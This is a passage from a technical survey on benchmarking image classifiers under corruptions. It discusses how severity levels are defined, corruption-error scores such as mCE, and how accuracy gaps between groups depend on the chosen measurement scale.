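*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, which tests models that answer questions about pictures, sets severity levels by a more explicit rule. If a parameter has a fixed range, the five levels divide that range. If it has no upper limit, level 5 is the highest value at which people can still recognise the image, and the other levels divide the range below it. This gives level 5 a defined meaning, but equal steps in a parameter may not increase difficulty equally.

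Zhang and colleagues instead used target values of PSNR and SSIM to set severity levels in their study of concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score an image on named concepts and then compute the label from those scores. They used four ImageNet-C corruptions and added six of their own, which imitate faults such as dead pixels, lost scan lines and a large object blocking the view. Before testing any model, they adjusted the six so that damage grew steadily with the level, from a PSNR of about 25 dB at level 1 to between 12 and 14 dB at level 5, where the target SSIM was 0.30 to 0.40.

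At level 5, the six new corruption types come close to the target PSNR, with values between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, but miss the target SSIM, with values between 0.14 and 0.67. A corruption with only one adjustable parameter usually cannot match both targets at once.

Accuracy at the same level also varied across corruption types. The three models classified 70% to 75% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. At level 5, their accuracy was 5% to 9% under Gaussian noise and 47% to 54% when a patch covered 30% of the picture, even though the patch has the lower PSNR. The noise alters every part of the image, while the patch leaves 70% of it intact. SSIM ranks these two correctly but fails on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. At level 5, salt-and-pepper noise has a lower PSNR and SSIM than Gaussian noise, yet Gaussian noise reduced every model's accuracy more. Zhang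 and colleagues conclude that their levels are comparable within a corruption type but do not represent equal difficulty across types.

Testers can also set levels in physical units. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, corrupted pictures of crowds to test programs that count people. They set low light by a multiplier on the camera's exposure and video compression by the encoder's own quality setting. For motion blur, they used the typical distance between neighbouring heads as the unit, so that the blur had a similar effect on near and distant crowds. With such units, or with a blur filter measured in millimetres for mammograms, a tester can see which real situation a level represents. However, some types of corruption are still harder than others. Averaged over three levels, 26 models and four datasets, defocus of the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 99%, while a cast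 shadow raised it by 12%.

### A continuous scale of visual change

Levels also leave gaps between them. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced them with a continuous scale based on visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF uses a statistical model of images and of human vision to estimate how much of the information in the original a viewer could still extract from the corrupted version. Their measure of visual change is

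$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big),$$

which is 0 when the picture has lost nothing and 1 when it has lost everything.

Their program picks a random parameter value from the whole allowed range, corrupts an image with it and computes $\Delta_v$ for that image. It then sorts the images into 40 bins by $\Delta_v$, calculates accuracy in each bin and fits a smooth falling curve. An image's place on the scale thus depends on how much that image changed, regardless of the parameter value. This matters because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the same brightening can make objects harder to see in a bright image and easier in a dark one.

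On this scale, ImageNet-C's images cover 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Almost none of the Gaussian noise images fall below 0.5, so testing on them would not show a gap between groups that opened under faint noise. Leaving out part of the range can also change which model looks better. One network beat a closely related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but did worse than it over the full scale.

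To compare the scale with human performance, Shen and colleagues showed images with 14 types of corruption to 7,718 people online, each image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. Human accuracy fell slowly as $\Delta_v$ rose, then quickly after a turning point. The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. Other types, including frost and motion blur, had different turning points and slopes. Equal $\Delta_v$ therefore meant roughly equal difficulty for people within the noise family or within that group of blurs, but not across all types. It did not guarantee equal difficulty for networks either. Most networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people did equally well on both. VIF also applies only to changes in pixel values, so it cannot grade elastic distortion.

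Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, go a step further and use human accuracy itself as the scale. They took existing data on 65 conditions, each one level of one distortion, with four participants per condition. For each participant they converted accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. A condition's score is then

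$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the mean logits on distorted and undistorted images and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. If people were right on 95% of clean images and 80% of distorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ were 0.5, the score would be about −3.1.

Conditions with equal scores on this scale are equally difficult for people by construction. The pattern of people's mistakes also depended more on a condition's difficulty than on the type of distortion. But each condition requires new human data, and four participants give only a rough estimate of its difficulty.

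### The same level on two groups' pictures

The group gap $A_a(c,s)-A_b(c,s)$ compares two groups under one corruption type at one level, which avoids the problem of unequal types. The same setting, such as a given change in brightness, can still damage one group's pictures more than the other's, so the gap may not compare the groups at equal damage.

Shot noise also affects light and dark skin differently at the same severity level. *ConwayNet* simulates it by drawing a random count with mean $cx$ for a pixel of value $x$ and dividing the count by $c$, which is 12 at level 3. The result has variance $x/c$ before clipping. Suppose light skin has a value of 0.8, dark skin has a value of 0.2, and a mole on each is half as bright as the skin around it. On the light skin, the mole differs from its surroundings by 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.26. On the dark skin, the difference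 is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the mole is half as distinct relative to the noise. Yet the photograph of dark skin would seem less damaged by PSNR, which is about 18 dB for the dark skin and 12 dB for the light skin. The pixel values are invented, but the same relation holds for any pair of light and dark surfaces.

Picture size can have a similar effect. ImageNet-C's strongest defocus blur uses a disc that spans 9% of a 224-pixel picture but would span only half a per cent of a 4,000-pixel one. If one group's photographs came from higher-resolution cameras and the tester blurred them at full size, that group would get a much milder test. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of programs that look for missing people in aerial photographs, defines blur lengths per 1,000 pixels of the longer side to account for this.

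*AegisBench* also checks, on 20 pictures, that a chosen image statistic changes steadily on average from level to level, though single pictures may go the other way. A tester comparing groups could run the same check within each group. Sorting pictures by $\Delta_v$, as Shen and colleagues do, would allow comparisons at equal visual change. Even then, as the mole example suggests, a measure computed over the whole picture may miss damage to the small part that matters.

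### Where the scale should stop

At the highest severity levels, a corrupted picture may no longer show the object its label names. In the extended scale of *ConwayNet*, the strongest shot noise sets each colour value of a white pixel to zero with a probability of two-thirds. There is a good argument for ending the test before the object is lost. The label comes from the clean photograph, so if the corruption has removed everything that distinguishes a toucan from a pelican, no classifier could recover the answer, and a wrong answer should not count as an error. A difference between groups would then reflect what the corruption removed from each group's pictures.

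A severity limit based on this argument should depend on the corruption type. Leaving out level 5 for every type would be crude, because JPEG compression at level 5 leaves an SSIM of 0.71, higher than Gaussian noise leaves at level 1, and hides hardly anything.

It is also hard to say when a picture has become unrecognisable, because networks can sometimes recognise pictures that people cannot. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) found that networks trained on one kind of distortion consistently beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the three best models were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.85. So even when people can no longer recognise the pictures, a gap may still show that a network uses the remaining evidence better for one group. But a doctor could not check the network's answer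 by looking at such a picture, so a clinic would do better to ask for another photograph.

If people must be able to check a classifier's answers, human accuracy is a sensible guide to the highest severity to test, provided the tester measures that accuracy separately for each group. The figures below are invented and assume ten possible labels, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Level | People, group $a$ | People, group $b$ | Classifier, group $a$ | Classifier, group $b$ |
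|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 40% | 11% |

At level 3, people classify both groups' pictures about equally well, so the classifier's 20-point gap is a failure of the classifier. At level 4, its gap is 28 points, but people show the same gap, so the pictures alone could account for it. At level 5, people are close to guessing on group $b$, and the test should already have stopped. Averaging human accuracy over equal numbers of both groups would give 74% at level 4 and hide the gap between them.

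The threshold is a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues found that people did significantly better than chance in 54 of their 65 conditions, and they considered the "extreme" conditions, where people were at chance, less interesting. But better than chance is a low bar. With 16 categories, people who were right only 15% of the time would pass it given enough trials. A tester could instead require that human accuracy for every group stay above, say, 80% of its value on clean images. It is best to fix the rule before seeing the classifier's results, because choosing it afterwards could make a gap appear or disappear.

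Collecting the human data is expensive but feasible. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 independent judgements. Doing so for two groups and all 75 combinations of corruption type and level in ImageNet-C would take about 37,000. Shen and colleagues collected some 70,000 judgements on corrupted images. They found that people respond similarly to several kinds of noise and blur, which suggests that a tester could use fewer judgements.

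The results would still depend on who looks at the pictures and for how long. Shen and colleagues allowed a fifth of a second, while the students in the LAION-C study had 2.5 seconds, and a longer look may move the point at which people start to guess. The choice of viewers matters even more. Doctors who have seldom seen a disease on dark skin may miss it in a slightly blurred photograph where a more experienced colleague could still see it. If their accuracy set the limit, the test would stop too early for images of dark skin and would not detect a weakness that the classifier shares with these doctors.

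## Summarising accuracy over several levels

A full ImageNet-C test produces 75 accuracy figures for each classifier, one for every combination of corruption type and level, plus its clean accuracy. Most researchers condense them into one score to rank classifiers. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with the benchmark.

### Corruption error and mCE

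The calculation uses errors, not accuracies. Let $E^f_{c,s}=1-A(c,s)$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at level $s$. To get the corruption error (CE) for one type, add up the errors at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

Papers usually multiply this by 100. A CE of 100 then means as many errors as AlexNet, and a CE of 50 means half as many. The mCE is the average over the 15 types:

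$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

CE divides a classifier's error by AlexNet's because some corruption types are much harder than others. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five levels, was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. A classifier with an error of 50% on each is only a little better than AlexNet on brightness (a CE of 88.5) but far better on impulse noise (a CE of 54.2).

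Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case CE is the average error. But the choice of baseline can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model R misclassifies 30% of images under brightness and 80% under impulse noise, while model S misclassifies 36% and 73%. S has the lower average error (54.5% against 55%), but R has the lower average CE (69.9 against 71.4). Reducing the brightness error by one percentage point lowers average CE 1.6 times as much as the same reduction for impulse noise, only because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightened images.

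### Relative mCE and the 2019 finding

A classifier can have a low mCE just because it is accurate on clean images. To isolate the loss that corruption causes, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{c,s}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

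The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types. In 2019 the two scores told different stories about the progress of the previous years:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 had a clearly better mCE than AlexNet but a slightly worse relative mCE, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. The newer ResNeXt networks improved on both scores.

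The conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. ResNet-50's average loss of accuracy, calculated from the published scores, was about 37 points, and AlexNet's was about 35. As a proportion of clean accuracy, however, the losses were 49% and 63%, so the newer network, ResNet-50, was more robust by that measure.

The failure rate that Zimmerli and colleagues use is a proportional measure of this kind, and it compares each model with its own performance on clean images. Where they lacked the matching clean images, they used the proportional fall in accuracy instead. In a check on 19 kinds of change, this substitute was about 3 percentage points too low on average, because images that the model classified wrongly before the change but correctly after it offset some of the losses.

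Relative mCE is also sensitive to corruption types that hardly affected AlexNet, since the divisor is then small. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative CE of 229 for JPEG compression, which alone raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 117.9.

### Two models with the same corruption error

An invented example shows how much a sum over levels can conceal. Models P and Q have these error rates under one corruption type:

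| Model | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum, levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 65% | 90% | 265 |
| Q | 40% | 45% | 48% | 52% | 57% | 63% | 265 |

If the reference model's errors sum to 395, both models have a CE of 265/395, or 67.1%. The CE therefore doesn't show that P is better up to level 3 and Q is much better at level 5. Someone whose images are mostly slightly blurred should choose P, and someone who expects heavily blurred images should choose Q.

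Relative CE does separate the models, but in a way that could mislead. With a reference clean error of 43.5%, the divisor is 395 − 5 × 43.5 = 177.5. P scores (265 − 125)/177.5, or 78.9, and Q scores (265 − 200)/177.5, or 36.6. Q looks more than twice as good largely because its clean accuracy is 15 points lower, which leaves it less accuracy to lose, so a relative score should be reported with the clean error.

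When classifiers are tested at only one level, the choice of level determines which one ranks higher. P leads by 7 points at level 3, but Q leads by 27 at level 5. Rankings of real models can also change with severity. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on computer-generated pictures in which snow, fog or an artistic style grows gradually stronger. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a common type of network) lost less accuracy than its rivals at low strength but more at high strength.

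Averages over types and levels can also hide cases where a method does harm. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) examined methods that adjust a trained network to the unlabelled images it is receiving. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with small images in ten classes. One method, TENT, changes a few of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident.

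| Level | Accuracy without TENT | Accuracy with TENT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.87% | 3.97 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 89.12% | 7.78 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 87.55% | 12.63 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 84.79% | 17.15 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 81.42% | 24.93 |

The average gain is 13.29 points, but it is about 28 points for noise and 5 for weather. Each of the three methods in the study lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations. These were mostly mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadjusted network was already right at least 90% of the time. A developer who expects mostly good images might therefore do better without the method, despite its average gain.

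At level 5 alone, the gain looks almost twice as large as the average. *Tempora* (2026), which studies how such methods perform under time limits, follows earlier papers in evaluating nine of them on ImageNet-C at level 5 only. This is suitable for comparing methods on severely corrupted images, but it can't show whether a method reduces accuracy on mildly corrupted ones.

### Curves, areas and thresholds

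The simplest alternative to a single score is to plot accuracy against severity for each corruption type. This would show that the curves for P and Q cross between levels 3 and 4. But fifteen curves for each of forty models are hard to compare by eye, and ranking models on a leaderboard requires a single score.

The area under the curve condenses it while including clean accuracy. Joining the points by straight lines gives

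$$\mathrm{Area}_c=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=0}^{4}\frac{A(c,s)+A(c,s+1)}{2}.$$

P has an area of 53.5% and Q 49.3%, so they are no longer tied. The difference is partly due to convention, because the formula includes clean accuracy, where P leads, and gives level 5 half the weight of each of levels 1 to 4. It also treats all steps between levels as equal, although they differ in difficulty.

Shen and colleagues avoid the uneven steps by computing the area over their continuous scale of visual change. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version had a larger area.

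An area is still an average, so a lead in one part of the range can cancel a deficit in another. Reporting the two leads separately shows when the curves cross. Shen and colleagues do this in their comparison with people. Under frost, people's lead over an ordinary ResNet-50 made up 48% of the area under the human curve, while the network's lead over people made up 1% of the area under its own. For models P and Q, P's lead adds 8.1 points to the difference in area and Q's lead subtracts 3.9, leaving the net 4.2.

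A third option is threshold severity, the level at which accuracy falls below a set floor. This is easy to connect to a practical requirement, but the floor may decide the winner:

| Floor | Last level at which P meets it | Last level at which Q meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 3 | 2 |
| 40% accuracy | 3 | 4 |

A hospital that has already decided what accuracy it needs can use such a score. A general leaderboard has no obvious floor to choose.

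Threshold severity is also reliable only if accuracy falls steadily as severity rises, which is not always the case. When Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models, mild glass blur lowered scores more than medium, and medium more than strong. With a pattern like this, a model could drop below the floor at a mild level and rise above it again at a stronger one. The safest rule is to report the highest level up to which accuracy never falls below the floor.

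Dünkel and colleagues apply the threshold idea to single images. An image's failure point is the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong, and a histogram of these points shows whether failures build up gradually or cluster around one strength. Failures built up gradually under snow, but many occurred at about the same strength in the cartoon style, possibly because classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. The share of images that have failed by a given level can be higher than the error rate at that level, because some images that fail at a lower level are classified correctly again at a higher one.

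### What recent papers and leaderboards report

Papers still commonly report a single mCE figure. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large network trained on images without labels and uses mCE to compare it with its main rivals. The test keeps each network's weights fixed and trains only a simple classifier on top, using clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
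| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

The mCE score adds information beyond clean accuracy, which varies by only two points. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on clean images but does much worse on corrupted ones. However, readers cannot tell from DINOv3's score of 19.6 whether its remaining errors are spread over all 75 combinations or concentrated in a few. The unit is also awkward. AlexNet's average error was about 79%, so an mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15%, and it would be easier to print that figure directly.

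The public leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* ranks models by mCE, and an April 2023 entry puts DINOv2 first at 28.2. *DINOv3* reports 24.1 for DINOv2. Both results come from a fixed network with a simple classifier on top, so the difference presumably lies in details such as image size or how the researchers tuned that classifier. The 4.1-point difference is larger than DINOv3's lead over PEcore, so comparing mCE scores from different papers is risky even when the formula is the same. A copy of the ImageNet-C project page hosted by Ecosyste.ms has a separate leaderboard for ResNet-50 that lists clean error beside mCE, so readers can at least see each model's error before corruption.

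The formula for mCE also varies between papers. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) defines it as the error under one corruption type, averaged over levels. Its new model scores 0.459 for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, which means that it misclassified 45.9% of the images. Under the original definition, the same score would mean that it made 45.9% as many errors as AlexNet. The paper also plots accuracy by level for five corruption types, which makes it easier to work out which definition it uses.

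Li and colleagues report average accuracy over all types and levels of LAION-C, along with a figure for each distortion and curves by level. Guha Majumdar and Saha also report the percentage of combinations in which a method does harm. Agnihotri and colleagues replace the mean with a network's worst score over the 15 types at level 3. Good results on easy types therefore cannot make up for a failure on a hard one, but the score depends on a single condition.

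Dünkel and colleagues urge researchers to report accuracy at several severity levels instead of one combined figure. They also rank their models by a single number, the relative corruption error against AlexNet. A paper can do both by ranking models by one score in its main table and printing each model's 75 accuracies and clean accuracy in an appendix. Readers could then recompute the score with another reference model, leave out levels that do not concern them, or weight the corruption types by how often they expect to meet them.

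## How a gap between groups is measured as severity rises

Dividing the test images into two groups turns the 75 accuracies into 150. A tester then has to choose how to compare the two groups' accuracies, and the common measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a corruption made a classifier less fair.

### What each measure counts as equal treatment

The simplest measure is the group gap, $A_a(c,s)-A_b(c,s)$. By this measure, a classifier treats the groups equally at a given severity level if it is equally accurate on both, regardless of its accuracy at other levels.

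Degradation disparity compares how much accuracy the two groups lose. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, introduced it for their work on fairer training methods. If $L_g$ is the change in a group's accuracy between clean and corrupted images, then

$$L_g=\big|A_g(c,0)-A_g(c,s)\big|,\qquad D=\big|L_a-L_b\big|.$$

Equal treatment here means equal losses in percentage points. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on group $a$ and from 75% to 65% on group $b$ has a disparity of zero, although it is 20 points less accurate on group $b$ throughout.

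When both groups lose accuracy, $D$ gives the size of the change in the group gap but not its direction. A disparity of 5 points could mean that the gap grew or shrank by 5 points. Writing $L_b-L_a$ without the outer bars restores the direction. The inner bars can hide a change in the gap when a corruption improves one group's accuracy. If group $b$ loses 3 points and group $a$ gains 3, then $D$ is zero, although the gap has changed by 6 points.

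The written definition also measures clean performance on the training images, whereas the experiments in *FairSAM* use clean test images. Test images are the better choice because a network usually does better on images it was trained on. A drop in performance measured from the training images would combine the loss of that advantage with the effect of the corruption.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, $\min_g A_g(c,s)$. It tests whether every group reaches a set minimum, without comparing the groups to each other. If the minimum is 80%, a classifier that scores 99% and 80% on two groups passes, while one that scores 79% on both fails. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses the same idea to audit how well networks resist attacks on each object class, and links it to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges an arrangement by how its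 worst-off members fare.

Two further measures are ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers per wrong one, so an accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4. The odds ratio and the error ratio are

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{A_a/(1-A_a)}{A_b/(1-A_b)},\qquad \mathrm{ER}=\frac{1-A_b}{1-A_a}.$$

The error ratio and the odds ratio both equal 1 when the groups have the same accuracy and exceed 1 when group $b$ does worse. The odds ratio is the error ratio multiplied by the ratio of the groups' accuracies, $A_a/A_b$, so the two are nearly equal when both accuracies are high. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) uses a variant of the error ratio that divides the error on images with some feature, such as an unusual pose, by the model's overall error.

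Stability measures dispense with correct labels. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested programs that draw a rectangle around each face in a photograph. Their four photo collections had no reference rectangles, so they treated each program's output on the clean photograph as the truth and scored how closely its output on the corrupted copy matched. They then compared groups by odds ratio, reading a value above 1 as a bias against the second group. For a classifier, the equivalent is the share of answers that stay the same:

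$$S_g(c,s)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c_s(x_i))=f(x_i)\big].$$

Under this measure, treatment is equal if the corruption changes the two groups' answers equally often. This isolates the effect of the corruption, as Dooley and colleagues intended, and works on unlabelled photographs. But a classifier that labels a melanoma harmless in both the clean and the blurred photograph counts as stable. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of group $a$'s clean images and 70% of group $b$'s, and a corruption changes a tenth of all answers in each group from right to wrong. Stability is 90% for both groups, but accuracy on the corrupted images is 85% for group $a$ and 60% for group $b$.

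### Three invented cases

The cases below show how much the measures can differ. In case 3, the classifier chooses among ten labels, so its chance level is 10%. The last row uses the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 99% becomes 2.33.

| Measure (clean → corrupted) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
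|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group $a$ | 99% → 90% | 90% → 65% | 90% → 10% |
| Accuracy, group $b$ | 97% → 80% | 80% → 60% | 80% → 10% |
| Group gap, in points | 2 → 10 | 10 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
| Degradation disparity, in points | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 97% → 80% | 80% → 60% | 80% → 10% |
| Error ratio | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1.14 | 2 → 1 |
| Odds ratio | 3.06 → 2.25 | 2.25 → 1.24 | 2.25 → 1 |
| Difference in probits | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0 |

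In case 1, the accuracy gap between the groups grows fivefold, the error ratio and the odds ratio both fall, and the difference on the probit scale barely changes. A report could therefore truthfully state that the corruption widened the gap, narrowed it or left it almost unchanged. Even two ratios can disagree, because the ratio of the accuracies rises from 1.02 to 1.13 while the ratio of the error rates falls.

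In case 2, group $a$, which starts ahead, loses 25 points of accuracy and group $b$ loses 20. The gap halves and both ratios move towards 1, yet degradation disparity is 5 points. That figure doesn't show which group lost more, so a reader who saw only it might wrongly assume that the corruption had hurt the worse-served group more. The same thing happens with real networks. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests on faces, an ordinary network's gap shrank from 9.0 to 6.0 points, which gave a disparity of 3.0. The gap can also shrink without either group gaining, as in case 2, where group $b$'s accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

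In case 3, the gap is zero and both ratios are 1, but the classifier performs at chance. Worst-group accuracy is the only measure in the table that shows this. The degradation disparity of 10 points is just the gap on clean images.

Amerehi and Healy's results are close to case 3, though they used adversarial attacks instead of corruptions. They measured a ResNet-50's error on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On clean images, the average error was 20.87%, with a standard deviation between classes of 15.65 points. Under attack, the average error rose to 94.06% and the standard deviation fell to 4.71 points, because the network was failing on nearly all the classes. However, the standard deviation divided by average accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.79, which means the little accuracy that remained was spread very unevenly between classes.

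As severity rises, accuracy does not always fall to the same level for every group. Suppose a tumour classifier answers "no tumour" whenever a picture is too corrupted for it to classify, and that 95% of group $a$'s pictures but only 60% of group $b$'s are free of tumours. Once the corruption is severe enough that it gives this answer for every picture, its accuracy will be 95% on group $a$ and 60% on group $b$, a gap of 35 points, although it detects no tumours in either group.

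### Why "the gap widened" depends on the scale

Decades ago, psychologists encountered the problem described in case 1. They often use the share of items people recall to study something they cannot observe, such as the strength of a memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that researchers rarely know how the two are related, beyond assuming that a stronger memory produces more correct answers.

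Loftus took one invented set of results, in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another, and drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. All four curves fitted the scores. Under two of them, the quality declined faster in the condition where people seemed to forget faster. Under the third it declined equally in both conditions, and under the fourth it declined faster in the other condition.

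Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction because the effect of one factor (here, the corruption) depends on another (the group). An interaction is removable if the scores can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that the two effects are equal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the idea with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time.

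In a hypothetical experiment similar to a corruption test, younger and older people decide quickly whether a string of letters is a word, and some of the strings are visually degraded. The degradation slows the older people by more milliseconds than the younger ones. In a standard model of such decisions, however, it may have reduced the evidence gathered per second by the same amount in both groups. The extra delay would then arise because the same loss adds more time when evidence is already weak.

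Case 1 is removable in the same way. On the probit scale, the corruption lowers both groups by about 1.04 units, from 2.33 to 1.28 and from 1.88 to 0.84. We would expect these results if the corruption did the same damage to both groups and group $a$ just started further from the point where errors become common.

Even the narrowing in case 2, which appears on every scale in the table, is removable in principle. A scale that stretched the range between 60% and 65% enough would show the gap widening, although nobody has a good reason to use one. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue more broadly that, when comparing two groups under two conditions, one can never interpret the smallest of the three effects (group, condition and their interaction).

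Some patterns remain under any rescaling of accuracy that preserves order. If group $a$ is more accurate on clean images, by 95% to 92%, and group $b$ is more accurate at level 3, by 80% to 70%, the reversal appears on every such scale. If a corruption raises one group's accuracy and lowers the other's, as mild brightening might do when one group's photographs are too dark, these opposite changes also appear on every such scale.

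Fairness testers worry most about equal accuracy on clean images and unequal accuracy on degraded ones, which is a borderline case. If the clean accuracies are identical, any rescaling keeps them equal and leaves a gap at the higher severity level. But a test can't easily establish exact equality, especially near 100%. With 200 images per group, accuracies of 99% and 97% mean two errors against six, a difference that could easily be chance. A tester who called those accuracies equal would treat case 1 as evidence that the corruption affects group $b$ more, which the data don't support. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against claims based on a condition that was too easy or too hard for differences to show.

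Gaps are also hard to interpret when the corruption is too severe. Once the images become unrecognisable, accuracy falls to chance, so two groups with the same chance level must converge, however differently the corruption affected them at lower severities. A gap that shrinks between levels 4 and 5 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has begun to treat the groups more equally.

Researchers easily overlook that rescaling a measure can remove an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave invented results with such an interaction to 100 psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that it was removable. They also examined 66 interactions published in a journal on ageing in 2008 and found only four that would clearly survive any rescaling.

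### Counting people or comparing sensitivity

A good argument for absolute differences is that they can be converted into numbers of people. If the classifier in case 1 serves 10,000 people in each group, it misclassifies 200 more people in group $b$ than in group $a$ when the images are clean and 1,000 more when they are corrupted. That increase of 800 people is the same whatever scale is used to compare the error rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to claims of this kind. They agreed with a reviewer that it is useful to know whether older people forget more in a week than younger people do. They object only when a researcher treats a difference in observed scores as a difference in the process behind them.

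The odds ratio measures harm poorly for the same reason. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.8% roughly halves the odds of a correct answer, as does a fall from 80% to 67%, but the first affects one more person in a thousand and the second affects about 130 more.

The case for odds or probits is that they come closer to comparing sensitivity, meaning how strongly the corruption affects the classifier's ability to recognise each group's pictures. A group at 99% can lose much more of that ability than a group at 80% before its accuracy visibly drops. Sensitivity should matter to a developer who wants to know whether group $b$'s pictures need special treatment, and absolute differences can give a misleading picture of it. Image researchers already use such scales. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), for example, plots models' accuracy on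 pictures with an unusual pose or background against their overall accuracy, with both axes in probits.

However, the probit scale may not be the right one, and in case 1 it gives a different answer from the odds ratio. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them. They also suggest matching the groups at the start, which for images would mean comparing subsets of the two groups with the same clean accuracy. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier can skip these steps, since it mainly needs to know each group's accuracy at the severities it expects.

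### Object classes as groups

Most of the research on uneven robustness has compared object classes instead of kinds of people, because every labelled test set already contains them.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found large differences in accuracy between classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though every class has the same number of training images. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy on clean images, and networks often mistook one for the other. Benz and colleagues then tested a ResNet-56 on adversarial examples and on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C. The weakest class on adversarial examples was cat (class 4 in the paper, which counts from 1), but under most of the natural corruptions it was dog (class 6), by a clear margin for frost and pixelation. A developer who used an attack to find the weakest class would therefore have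 picked the wrong one for images with frost or pixelation.

Under Gaussian noise, one class did strikingly better than the rest. This was number 7, the frog. But the network also labelled many noisy pictures of other things "frog", so part of its success came from giving that answer so often. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d-prime,

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

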